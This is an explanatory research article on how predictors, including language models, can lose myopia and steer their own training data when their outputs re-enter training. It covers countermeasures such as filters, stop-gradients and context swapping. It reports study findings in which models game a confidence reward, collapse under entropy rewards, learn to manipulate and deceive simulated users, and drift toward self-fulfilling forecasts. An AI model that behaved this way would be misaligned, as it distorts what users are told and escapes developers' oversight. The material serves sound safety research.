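# Design measures for keeping predictors myopic when their outputs re-enter training

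## What myopia means for a predictor, and how outputs return to training

A predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to data or events, such as the next word of a text or the outcome of an election. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin as predictors of text. Predictors interest AI safety researchers because a system that only forecasts seems less dangerous than one that acts to produce results. This apparent safety depends largely on a property called myopia. Roughly, a myopic predictor gives its best answer to the current question and does not choose answers for their later effects.

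Ordinary training gives some reason to expect myopia, because the data exist before the model predicts them. Re-entry, the return of a model's outputs to later training data, weakens that reason. Outputs can return directly, as text, or indirectly, through their effects on people and events. Researchers have proposed countermeasures such as filtering the data, hiding some predictions, and changing how predictions are scored. Judging any of these requires knowing what training rewards when no outputs return.

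### How a predictor learns

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how language models are normally trained. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for all". Given the words up to "for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, for a loss of about 0.82. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of about 0.11.

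Over a stretch of T tokens the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/T) Σ −log p_θ(w_{t+1} | w_1, …, w_t)

where θ stands for the model's weights and the w's are the tokens of the text. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how L would change with each weight, and gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The model's own guess plays no further part. Whatever it predicted at one position, the next position starts from the true text, a practice known as teacher forcing.

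In this formula θ appears only inside p. The tokens do not depend on it. That is the fixed-data assumption: training data do not depend on what the model being trained outputs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of what happens when the assumption fails, give a decomposition that shows what it rules out. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D, and let D(θ) be the data that arise once people deploy θ. If φ is the model now in use, then

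Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" to mean reducing the term outside the brackets by fitting the model to the data as they stand. The bracketed term measures "steering", where a model lowers its loss by changing the data so that they are easier to predict. If the data are fixed, D(θ) and D(φ) are the same distribution, so the bracketed term is zero and steering can't lower the loss.

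Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, reaches the same conclusion without the algebra. He calls most of what the field describes as prediction "postdiction", a guess about something that has already happened. When a language model guesses a hidden word, someone probably wrote that word years earlier, and the guess cannot change it. Byrnes allows for one exotic exception, a model whose computations happen to corrupt the memory that stores its loss. He argues that trial-and-error search would reliably build on such an accident but backpropagation would not, because backpropagation differentiates the loss as the programmers defined it, not the corrupted value in memory.

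### Three senses of myopia

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on an AI safety forum, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) sorts this literature's uses of "myopia" into three kinds and finds that language-model training ensures at most one of them.

Cognitive myopia means not considering the future at all. Training on text discourages it, because looking ahead improves the current prediction. For example, a model can better predict the next move in a chess game record if it works out how the opponent will reply. Even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows.

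Prediction myopia means not trading accuracy on the present token for accuracy on later ones. Next-token training doesn't guarantee this, even though each position has its own loss. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the computation at each position can read intermediate results from earlier positions through attention. The loss at a later token sends its gradient back along those connections, so training shapes the work at one token partly for the benefit of later ones. janus cites research on where models recall facts as evidence. On reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves the tower's location, though the next word is almost certainly "is". This shows that the model prepares for later tokens, but it doesn't measure any loss of accuracy on the present one. Such a loss should appear only where the model has too little capacity to do both. Developers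 could block the gradients that run through attention, though the model would perform somewhat worse.

A consequence-blind predictor, by contrast, does not choose outputs for their effects on the world or on later data. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein introduced the term in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) for systems that answer questions without taking the effects of their answers into account. The objective of training on human-written text is consequence-blind, janus argues, because the model's outputs cannot have caused the text.

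Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on janus's post, offers a toy model that separates prediction myopia from consequence-blindness, which are easy to confuse. Each training example has an input x and two quantities to predict in turn, z1 and then z2. A shared component f processes x. One head, g1, predicts z1 from f's output, and another, g2, predicts z2 from f's output and the true value of z1. If f is small, training will sacrifice some accuracy on z1 to gain more on z2, so prediction myopia fails.

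Suppose that z2 is trivial to predict when z1 is 0 and difficult when z1 is 1. A predictor that steered would predict 0 more often than the data warrant. Training does not encourage this, because g2 receives the true z1 whatever g1 predicted. If 0 and 1 are equally common, raising the predicted probability of 0 from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected loss on z1 from 0.69 to 1.20 and leaves the loss on z2 unchanged. Oesterheld adds that the result for f depends on g2 receiving the true value. If g2 instead received g1's guess during training, which would be a small-scale case of re-entry, training would push f to shape that guess in ways that help g2.

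Consequence-blindness is the sense of myopia that re-entry can undermine. It does not limit what a predictor writes. A consequence-blind predictor of ruthless people will still write ruthless plans, on behalf of the character it is predicting. Consequence-blindness can also make predictions less accurate. A traffic service that ignores its own influence will announce that a road is clear, and the announcement will prove wrong because it sends drivers onto that road.

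### A myopic objective does not guarantee a myopic model

Knowing what training rewards is not enough to tell what a model trained on historical data will compute. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) observes that such a model has never seen a case where its own prediction affected the outcome, so it had no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it. For example, suppose a model learned from old stock prices and news and now forecasts next year's price for people who trade on the forecast. It might have learned to forecast the price as if nobody would see the forecast, or to forecast the price that will result once everybody has seen it. Both rules earn the same loss on the historical data. Their forecasts differ only after deployment, when the second rule could predict a fall that comes true because the forecast makes traders sell.

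A worse possibility is a model that plans for distant effects even though no gradient ever rewarded it for doing so. Byrnes and Evan Hubinger debated this under Byrnes's post. Hubinger argued that a model with goals in the world might arise because it is simple to specify, even if training never selects for its effects. Byrnes answered that guessing hidden data requires no real-world planning, so a model that can't plan should be simpler still. Hubinger replied that planning may come along with skills that prediction does require, such as building models and searching over strategies. Neither had an experiment to settle the question, and Byrnes called part of his own case a low-confidence hunch. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia may well be the default outcome of much predictive training, but they know of no way to guarantee it or make it more likely. A measure that restores the fixed-data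 assumption therefore removes a reason for steering to develop, but it doesn't prevent any long-term planning that might arise without being rewarded.

### Routes of re-entry

According to janus, the argument for consequence-blindness partly fails when models train on text that language models wrote or influenced, though the post does not settle the theoretical or practical implications. Such text enters the training set in several ways.

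Scraped text is the largest source by volume. Language models learn mainly from copies of the public web, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one crawlable page in four contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures cover pages before developers filter them, so the share in a finished training set may differ considerably.

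Synthetic data is text that a model writes or transforms for use in training, so its return is deliberate and the developer at least knows where it came from. Developers also deliberately train on logged conversations and feedback. In preference alignment, the last of the three training stages that Jurafsky and Martin describe, people typically compare two continuations of the same text and mark one as accepted and the other as rejected. The developer then trains the model to produce the accepted kind. When the model itself wrote the continuations, its outputs return to training with labels that depend on how they affected the person judging them.

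An output can also influence later training data even if none of its text is copied into that data. In an earlier post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes imagines asking a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then training it on journal articles about that material. People wrote the articles, but the model's answer determined which ones it was trained on.

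The last way outputs can return to training is through human behaviour. A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make the predicted traffic less likely. These effects re-enter training only when somebody records the altered outcome and trains a model on it, so a forecast may influence an election without ever affecting another model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle for models that developers retrain on the results of their own deployment.

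Byrnes uses an example to show how little such a loop requires. In it, people secretly read a model's running guesses about share prices and act on them, so predicted rises tend to come true and predicted falls often do not. Each update only corrects the model toward a price that is already fixed. But over many rounds the model stops predicting falls, and its forecasts drift toward self-fulfilling prophecies, although no part of the model aimed for them.

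### Whose outputs close the loop

A web page written by AI may come from the model now in training, an earlier version of it, or an unrelated system. The estimate of one page in four counts all three together, although they matter in different ways.

Outputs return to training most directly when developers keep updating a model on its own conversations or reward it for answers it has just given. The update changes the same weights that produced the output, so the data depend on θ and the steering term may be nonzero.

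Outputs return to training less directly when a model learns from its predecessor's text. While version five trains on pages that version four wrote, its outputs cannot change those pages. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe repeated retraining this way, with each new model minimising its loss on the data that the previous deployment produced. Within a single round, that is pure learning. A loop exists only across successive versions, and it can favour steering if developers choose which model to keep or copy by results that earlier outputs helped to shape. Hubinger and colleagues also note that data influenced by a close predecessor can contain something similar to self-reference, so a model learning to predict its predecessor is partly learning to predict a system like itself.

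*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that the predictor learn from a fixed dataset, that its deployed outputs generate no gradients, and that the outcomes of deployment not influence the selection of later predictors. A fixed dataset alone would not be enough, because selection could still let the results of one generation's deployment shape the next.

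The outputs of unrelated models do not create this kind of feedback loop. They may lower the quality of the training data or add another system's patterns to it, but the predictor did not cause them and cannot gain by changing them. A rival's model trained on this predictor's text does not count as unrelated, because its outputs can carry the predictor's influence back into training indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about models that are only similar to the predictor, since it might treat their outputs as evidence about its own and reason as though it controlled both.

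### Where each measure acts

A predictor's output influences the people who see it and the events that follow. The results enter a dataset, and the loss on that dataset is used to update the weights or choose a new model. Most of the measures break this loop at some point. Scoring rules leave it intact but are meant to remove the predictor's incentive to exploit it.

| Measure | What developers do | Where it acts |
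|---|---|---|
| Source records, dates and detectors | Leave out text that a model wrote | Between publication and the dataset |
| Watermarks | Put a hidden statistical mark in generated text so that later filters can find it | Between publication and the dataset |
| Stop-gradients | Have the training code treat a returned output as a constant | Between the loss and the weights behind that output |
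| Counterfactual training | Hide randomly chosen predictions from everyone and train only on those | Between the output and the people who would react to it |
| Fixed-dataset training | Keep deployed outputs and their results out of training and model selection | Between deployment and every later update or choice of model |
| Decoupled approval | Train on feedback about an output sampled independently of the one carried out | Between an output's effects and the feedback that trains the model |
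| Scoring rules, for one predictor or for several in competition | Design the score so that moving the outcome brings no advantage | On the incentive; the loop itself stays closed |

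## When returning outputs give training a reason to favour steering

When a predictor's outputs re-enter its training data, the predictor can improve its later scores by influencing those data. Training favours this steering only if some part of the process reinforces or selects for that improvement. Reinforcement learning and selection among trained models can do so, but ordinary gradient training on collected data does not.

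### Two parts of the gradient

Suppose that deploying a model with weights θ produces data in which an example z turns up with probability q_θ(z), and that the model's loss on z is ℓ(z; θ). Its average loss after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Σ q_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ)

The weights appear twice in this product, so the gradient has two terms. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a split equivalent to

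∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log q_θ(z)]

where E averages over the data that the deployed model produces. Following the first term changes the weights so that the model predicts those data better. Following the second changes them so that badly predicted examples turn up less often, which is steering.

When developers train on collected data, their code computes only the first term, because the data don't show how they would have differed under a slightly different model. Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing term by deploying a series of models and comparing the data each produced. Their method assumes that the data follow a known family of distributions. It also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has weights, which is practical for a model with a handful of weights but not for a language model with billions.

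A one-weight example from the same paper shows what difference the second term makes. The weight θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is zθ, and deployment produces values of z that average a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, gradient updates that use only the first term settle at θ = −0.5, where z and the loss both average zero. When both terms are counted, the best weight is −0.25, with an expected loss of −0.0625. It does better than −0.5 because deploying it produces more favourable data, even though a weight of −1 would have a lower loss on that same data.

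A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces, while a performatively optimal model achieves the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known ways to reach each. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Finding the optimum usually requires exploring widely how the data respond to different models, or having an explicit mathematical model of that response. Developers are therefore unlikely to reach the optimum by retraining alone.

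Training that leaves out the second term can still produce self-fulfilling predictions. In Byrnes's share-price example, forecasts drift toward them through corrections that each use only the first term. But nothing in such training favours the prophecy that is easiest to fulfil.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, a model's samples are scored, and the update makes high-scoring samples more likely. The usual update multiplies each sample's score by the gradient of its log probability. Treating the negative score as the loss turns this product into the second term. The obstacle that Izzo and colleagues faced does not arise here, because the model itself generates the samples and the training code can calculate how likely each one was.

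The effect is easiest to see in a language model scored on how well it predicts text that it has just written. The model's probabilities already match the frequencies in its samples, so the first term is zero on average, and the only remaining pressure is to write more predictable text. If the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, its expected loss is 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 the expected loss falls to 0.33, and if the model always writes the same word, it is zero.

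Researchers have run similar experiments, hoping that a model's confidence in its own answers could replace an answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy (low uncertainty about the next token) made training collapse. A different confidence measure, self-certainty, worked well when the model being trained computed the score as it was updated, and on mathematics problems it came close to training with correct answers. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the score instead, the model being trained learned to exploit it. Around the hundredth update, it began appending an already solved problem to its answer. Its score rose and its answers grew much longer, but its accuracy collapsed.

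*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar failure on programming tasks. One run that rewarded low token entropy peaked at 15.8% accuracy after 20 steps and ended at 8.3%, with degenerate answers about 8,174 tokens long and almost no entropy left. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not prevent collapse under this reward. These experiments rewarded confidence deliberately, so they show how strongly the second term can act once training uses it, but not that it can enter by accident.

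Training can also favour outputs that influence the people who judge them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found significantly more harmful behaviour. When the researchers gave the models a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often it was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. A model can therefore learn to influence its judges without writing down a plan to do so.

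### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Selection among models can reward steering even if every gradient update ignores it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiment on this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learner itself causes in the data.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour at better than chance rates. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a classifier has an incentive to memorise the test set because doing so would improve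 its score, but developers hide that incentive by withholding the test set during training. Similarly, when outputs re-enter training, an incentive to steer can be present but kept hidden by the training method.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner could improve its future results by giving up some performance now. They kept the tests simple so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed.

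In the first test, a supervised learner with no inputs predicts two numbers each round. Both have mean zero, so predicting zero for each minimises the expected squared error in the current round. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round instead of varying with variance σ². Predicting just above 0.5 raises the current expected loss by about 0.5² = 0.25 and lowers the next round's by σ², so steering reduces the total whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

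The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2 per round from the second round on. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm gave future rewards no weight. A properly myopic agent should therefore defect, so cooperation counts as failure in this test.

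Ordinary gradient learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the tests. Failures became more common as populations grew and as the intervals between replacements shortened.

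The outer loop can favour cooperation without looking further ahead. Learners failed even when selection came after every step and used only that step's reward. The payoffs may explain why. An agent that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, while a steady cooperator keeps earning 0. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and because of this correlation, even a one-step score tends to rank cooperators higher.

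Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To test the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one. To test correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agents acted at random 10% of the time and again gave no weight to future rewards. Ten of the 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last move, its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from steps that follow cooperation, where cooperating earns 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mainly from steps that follow defection, where defecting earns −1/2.

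The Q-learning failures depended on a contrived start. The researchers set the previous move to "cooperate" and gave each agent one invented memory of being punished for defecting. Every agent learned to defect without this setup, but cooperation persisted with it in some runs of 50,000 steps. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the later consequences of its actions, although the exception seems narrow.

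### Context swapping and the recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. They trained N learners in N copies of the environment and moved each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up reward, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner can return to benefit from its own cooperation before the outer loop compares scores. Context swapping requires that the copies not influence one another.

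In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning agents passed with swapping.

The third experiment simulated a news site. A small neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click and chooses one type for the top position. Each visitor belongs to a group, and seeing an article in that position increases the group's interest in similar articles. Groups that like what they see visit more often, and the others visit less often. The network can become more accurate because it has learned its visitors' tastes or because its audience has become easier to predict.

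Krueger and colleagues ran 20 matched trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and selection every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made visitors' interests change faster and further, and the mix of visitors change faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. At low accuracy, selection produced less change than ordinary training. The extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests a learner must already predict fairly well before selection can reward it for steering.

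Context swapping did not work well in this simulation, even though there were more learners than steps between selections. This may be partly because the simulation makes any article in the top position more popular. The audience therefore changes whether or not a learner benefits, and removing the learner's private benefit does not prevent that. This is the more worrying result for a developer, because a news site is much more like a real product than either of the small tests is.

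Most developers compare checkpoints, adjust settings and keep whichever model scores best, though few copy weights between models every few steps. If earlier outputs shaped the data behind those scores, this selection is also an outer loop that can reward steering. It compares fewer candidates over fewer rounds than frequent weight copying does, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests, small populations and long intervals between copies made failure less likely. How much steering such weak selection can produce in a large model is an open question.

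### Search inside the model

Steering can also come from how a trained model chooses its answers. A model might consider several possible forecasts, estimate how each would score and report the one with the best estimated score. If its estimates account for how people will react, it will favour forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict. This can happen even if no gradient passes through those reactions, because the model compares the forecasts itself. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes to remove the reward for choosing such forecasts by making predictors compete.

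The search need not include any notion of influence. A forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a hypothetical predictor that writes a story about the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. The predictor knows that a second, highly accurate predictor will make a forecast that guides an important decision. A story in which that forecast proves wrong is implausible, so the first predictor revises the forecast in its story. The new forecast changes the decision and therefore the events that follow, so the story needs another revision. The process can stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and the events agree.

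A search that keeps many candidate stories at once could reach the same result more directly. It would keep only the stories in which the trusted forecast comes true, including those in which it comes true because people believed it. The post's author conceded in the comments that this would not always happen, since a revision that repairs one part of a story can spoil another. The argument describes a possible kind of model but doesn't establish that training produces one.

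### Generalisation after deployment

A model can also begin to steer after training on data it never affected. Hubinger and colleagues observed that a rule that ignores the forecast's own influence and one that accounts for it fit historical data equally well. The model is more likely to learn the second rule if the data contain forecasts by others that visibly changed events. Years of financial news, for instance, include many analysts' predictions that moved prices. A model trained on that news could learn how forecasts influence people and later apply this to its own forecasts.

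To apply it, the model would need some way to tell its own outputs from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested for this ability. They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other models, and measured its uncertainty about each next token. The version trained as an assistant was clearly less uncertain when reading its own text. The version with only next-token training was about equally uncertain regardless of which model had written the answer. In a comparison of five assistant models, each was least uncertain on its own text, so the effect did not come from one model that happened to write predictably.

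The gap was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of loss using natural logarithms) at about 70 billion. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3, supervised training on example answers produced the gap, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

The first two of those stages used text that the model had not written, so a model can learn to recognise its own outputs without training on them. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming token is, given the model's earlier predictions. This signal is lower for text the model wrote, and a lower signal makes the model's next predictions more confident.

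The experiments on whether models recognise their own text weaken one reassuring assumption, that a language model has no way to tell when it is reading a record and when its outputs will have consequences. They did not test for steering, in which a model chooses words to make later ones easier to predict.

### How far the pressure for accuracy limits steering

Even if a predictor could gain from steering, it would usually lose some accuracy by doing so. Suppose that two continuations of a text are equally likely and that one of them would make the rest easier to predict. Favouring it raises the expected loss on the current token, so steering helps only if it reduces the loss on later tokens by more. Training on fixed text offers no such reduction, so the argument against steering holds for ordinary pretraining.

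The pressure for accuracy is weaker once training or selection counts later effects, because small distortions add very little loss. If the true probability is 0.5, reporting 0.55 adds only 0.005 to the expected loss, about a hundredth of what reporting 0.9 adds in Oesterheld's example. For small distortions, the added loss grows with the square of the distortion, but the benefit of influencing later data can grow in direct proportion to it. The gradient from accuracy is zero at the honest prediction, so even a small gradient from later effects is enough to move the model. The pressure for accuracy then limits how far a predictor steers but does not prevent steering.

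The pressure works better when a prediction must pass a threshold to have any influence. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, predicting 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss and brings no benefit, because only a prediction above 0.5 changes the next round. A learner that moves in small steps therefore sees its loss rise before it finds any benefit. An outer loop can get past this barrier if a learner happens to land above the threshold.

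The argument fails when a forecast influences the outcome used to score it. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast is accurate once published, and each has an expected loss of about 0.20, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs cases in which predictions exactly match the outcomes they produce but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

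If a forecast of 50% would also prove accurate, its expected loss would be 0.69. If a predictor started at 50% and learned only from the outcomes, its average update would be zero. An outer loop that compared the scores of several predictors would instead select one that forecast 5% or 95%, since both have the same, better expected score.

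## Excluding model-written text by source records, dates and detectors

The most direct way to stop a predictor's outputs from shaping its training is to leave them out of the dataset. Developers can filter pages by date, publisher or writing style, or compare them with records of what their own models wrote. How accurate these filters must be depends on how much model-written text there is.

### The share of web text that models write

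Estimates vary partly because some cover every page on the web and others only new ones. The estimate that about a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI text in August 2026 includes pages that people wrote years ago, and the share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English-language pages from the Internet Archive and classified roughly 35% of the websites published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and listicles, and found that about half of the new ones have been primarily AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

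Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages captured in July 2026, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts the share at 32.8% of English-only pages a month later. Both drew their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that is a main source of training text, and both used a detector called Open Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, and the other study corrected for the detector's errors, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap. Open Pangram catches about 72% of AI-generated English text on a standard benchmark, and correcting for that and a 1% false-alarm rate raises Pew's figure only to about 13%. Page preparation may explain some of the rest, since Pew scored all of a page's body text and the other study scored only main text of at least 500 characters.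 A developer filtering English pages therefore can't be sure whether about 13% or about 33% of them contain AI text.

### Date cutoffs

A date cutoff keeps only pages captured before chatbots came into wide use, which usually means before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such pages contain very little model-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages captured between 2019 and 2021. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote some web text in those years, but few people used them.

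The cutoff has to use the date an archive captured the page. Pew Research Center found that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and a site can add new text to an old page. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had to discard some supposedly pre-2022 web snippets from their test data because AI-written summaries had been added to them.

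A date cutoff is the only one of these filters that excludes the effects of a model's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. A page captured in 2020 cannot describe how people reacted to a chatbot's forecast in 2025. A detector might remove the forecast but would leave in news reports about what people did because of it.

A date cutoff prevents the predictor from learning from later text, and the loss grows every year. With a cutoff at ChatGPT's release, a model meant to forecast the 2028 elections would have no training data on the six years before them. Developers can put recent documents in the prompt, but the model can use only what fits there. In Pew's data, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship, so a cutoff at that date would discard nearly two apparently human pages for every page with signs of AI text. This estimate is rough, partly because pages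 with dates are not a random sample of the web.

A developer that cares only about consequence-blindness could choose a later cutoff date. For example, a company that released its first model in 2025 could keep all text written before that release, including text from other companies' AIs, because its own models could not have influenced it.

### Trusted sources and signed records

Another option is to keep recent pages only from publishers that seem unlikely to use AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026, 29.5% of pages on .com domains contained AI text, compared with 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Pew Research Center found lower rates, about 10% on .com and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

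Filtering by a domain's popularity works less well. The same researchers ranked domains by how many other important domains link to them. In the top tier, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, about half the overall rate, but a developer who kept only that tier would discard the other 97.3% of pages. Many of the top domains are platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix, which attract links for reasons unrelated to who writes their pages. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of pages and are made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, so a predictor trained without them would learn much less about ordinary life.

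Signed origin records would let developers judge each text separately. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, describes such a record, called a manifest, in its *Content Credentials* specification. A manifest contains information about where a file came from and a digital signature that reveals later tampering. A developer could remove any text whose manifest names a model as its source, or admit only text with a signed record of human origin, the kind of verification that Dolezal and colleagues recommend for public discussion online.

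Unlike an image file, plain text has no room for a manifest. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) describe the C2PA standard's workaround, which they brought to the Unicode Technical Committee for discussion in January 2026. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write a manifest into text as a string of these characters. They survive copying and pasting. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* offers this method and two others, which put the manifest in a comment block or in a web page's HTML. C2PA also allows manifests to be stored separately from the text.

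These records are easy to lose. Retyping a passage removes them, and so does any software that strips invisible characters, including the software developers use to clean scraped pages. Developers would therefore have to read the manifests before cleaning the text. A missing manifest is also poor evidence of human authorship, because anyone who wants to hide a model's involvement can delete it. A signature shows who vouched for a text but not who wrote it, since someone could sign a chatbot's answer as their own.

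### Detectors and their errors

Detectors need no records. A detector scores each passage, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the passage is to a language model, since models tend to write predictable text. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Watermark detectors look for a pattern deliberately added to the generating model's output.

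The best detectors now do very well on text written entirely by a model. Desai and colleagues tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model asked to judge each document, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

Running these detectors on a whole training set would be expensive. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model of similar accuracy. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion usable pages. If those pages were as long as the test documents, checking one snapshot would cost about $600 million with Pangram or $43 million with GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers who run their own models would pay less, but they would still have reason to prefer a small detector.

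Small detectors make many more mistakes. Open Pangram, which is built on a model with about 3 billion weights, catches 72% of AI-generated text in English but only 36% in other languages. Researchers measured these rates with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the human text in their test data. On real pages from before 2022, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates.

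Even commercial detectors often miss human writing that a model has edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited older abstracts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the same two products rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but false positives rose considerably when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". A developer who wants to remove edited text will therefore also lose more human writing. That may not be worth doing, because when a model only polishes an abstract, the claims are still the author's, so the text probably carries less of the model's influence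 than a full draft would.

Machine translation raises a similar problem, because a model produces the wording but the content comes from a person. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector for Kazakh that flagged 7.9% of machine translations from Russian. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A filter built on either detector would probably let most machine-translated text through.

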